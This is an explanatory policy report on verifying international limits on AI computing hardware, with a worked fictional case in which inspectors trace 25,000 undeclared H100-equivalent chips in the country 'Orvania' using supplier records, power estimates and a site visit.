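Inspectors could start counting chips now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Checking what the chips have computed is much harder. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that compliance with rules on data-centre computation could not yet be verified, but that five years of serious effort could change this. Their plan includes special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, where software could check confidential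 records without revealing them.

Baker and colleagues expect that countries would more readily trust a neutral inspectorate than a national one not to steal secrets, but that it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. They suggest a national inspectorate could hire citizens of other countries for some of the work.

### A yearly judgement on each state

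No organisation judges a state's AI projects each year, and none could do so fairly without an agreement to judge them against. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would collect the evidence and give all of it to the United States and China, which would each reach their own conclusions. Other members would have reason to want the technical body to publish its own judgement as well, since the two powers might disagree or overlook violations by their allies.

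An AI verifier should judge a country's chips and training runs rather than how dangerous its models are. Rost argues that nuclear inspectors don't have to be as capable as the people they inspect, but that someone measuring a model's abilities does. Counting chips is closer to nuclear inspection in this respect.

The IAEA's two levels of conclusion would be worth copying. An AI inspectorate could conclude that declared clusters had followed the rules, and draw conclusions about undeclared clusters only if it had also looked for them. It should then state the smallest cluster it could probably have found. For example, it could report "no sign of an undeclared cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents", which is a weaker claim than "no undeclared clusters" but one that other governments could plan around.

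A yearly report would be too slow by itself, because a state could buy chips, train a model and scatter the chips between two reports. The inspectorate could publish its conclusion every year but review each state whenever the register was updated, which under MIRI's draft would be at least every 90 days.

### A worked case: 25,000 missing H100-equivalents

Suppose a fictional country, Orvania, has joined an agreement with rules like those in MIRI's draft. It declares 60,000 H100-equivalents at four data centres. Suppliers report delivering 85,000 to Orvania, 25,000 more than it declared.

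Analysts first work out what sort of site they might be looking for. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, so 25,000 would need 25 MW. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 MW for 5,000 H100s gives 30 MW, or 33 MW with another tenth for cooling. If all the missing chips were H100s in one building, satellite images would probably show it. A building for 10,000 of them needs only about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small.

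The missing capacity might also consist of newer chips, which need less power for the same computing capacity. 25,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 18 MW of IT power at the ratio Epoch AI uses for Google's third building in Omaha, and about 5 MW at the ratio it uses for the fifth. The analysts should therefore ask the suppliers which models they delivered before searching for a 30 MW site.

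The gap itself, 29 percent of deliveries, is weak evidence of cheating. Epoch AI estimates that 20 to 40 percent of the AI computing capacity that companies had bought by the end of 2025 was not yet running. If Orvania's officials misread the rules and listed only working chips, they could easily have produced a gap of this size.

#### The query

The inspectorate asks Orvania to explain. Five days later it receives this answer:

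| Orvania's explanation | H100-equivalents | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in crates, delivered after the register closed | 9,000 | Compare serial numbers at the warehouse |
| Newer chips that the supplier and owner converted at different rates | 5,000 | Apply one rate to both lists |
| Chips resold to a neighbouring country | 4,000 | Look for them in the neighbour's register |
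| Clusters too small to register | 1,000 | Check a sample of sales records |
| Broken chips | 1,000 | Ask for the destruction certificates |

Each explanation is plausible at this scale. The 1,000 H100-equivalents in small clusters would need at least 63 owners with no more than 16 each, which is reasonable for universities and small companies. If Orvania had used the same explanation for all 25,000, it would have needed more than 1,500 owners. The broken chips may still breach the rules if nobody certified their destruction, but that would be much less serious than a secret project.

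If all five explanations hold up, 5,000 H100-equivalents are still unaccounted for. They would draw 5 to 7 MW if they were H100s, so they are no longer likely to show up in satellite images. But they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two months, and reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in about six days.

The suppliers' records are now more useful than the images. They show that a server company sent the missing chips to a freight firm, which delivered them to an industrial estate. A building there has recently received an 8 MW power connection. Orvania says the building is a cold store. Refrigeration also uses a lot of power day and night, so the electricity records fit both accounts, and the inspectorate asks to go inside.

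#### The visit

Officials watch the exits while Orvania prepares to open the building. What the inspectors find the next day could lead to very different conclusions:

- **Frozen food.** Orvania told the truth about the building, but the chips are still missing. The freight firm may have falsified its records, and the government may be a victim of smuggling.
- **Unopened crates.** The serial numbers match the suppliers' lists. Orvania's declaration was incomplete, but these chips have not trained anything. It corrects the register.
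- **A working cluster.** Orvania has clearly failed to declare it. The inspectors still have to find out from records and staff whether it trained a model above the limit or did something ordinary, such as answering customers' questions.
- **Empty racks.** Cables and cooling pipes suggest that somebody removed the computers, but nothing in the building shows what they computed.

If the inspectors find a working cluster, they also need to know who was responsible. A company might have hidden it from the government, much as South Korea said its officials had not known about the laser experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations they discover. A government that knew about the cluster and didn't report it would then share the blame, but proving that it knew could take much longer than finding the chips.

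Orvania might also refuse the visit. Baker and colleagues list several ways to increase the pressure when evidence remains unclear: a closer investigation of the suspicious site, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of a country's AI clusters, and partial penalties. They assume an H100 costs $2 an hour, so shutting down all 60,000 declared H100-equivalents would cost Orvania about $2.9 million a day. That might persuade a government that had only been slow to cooperate, but it would not stop the 5,000 missing H100-equivalents, which could finish a run above MIRI's limit within a week.
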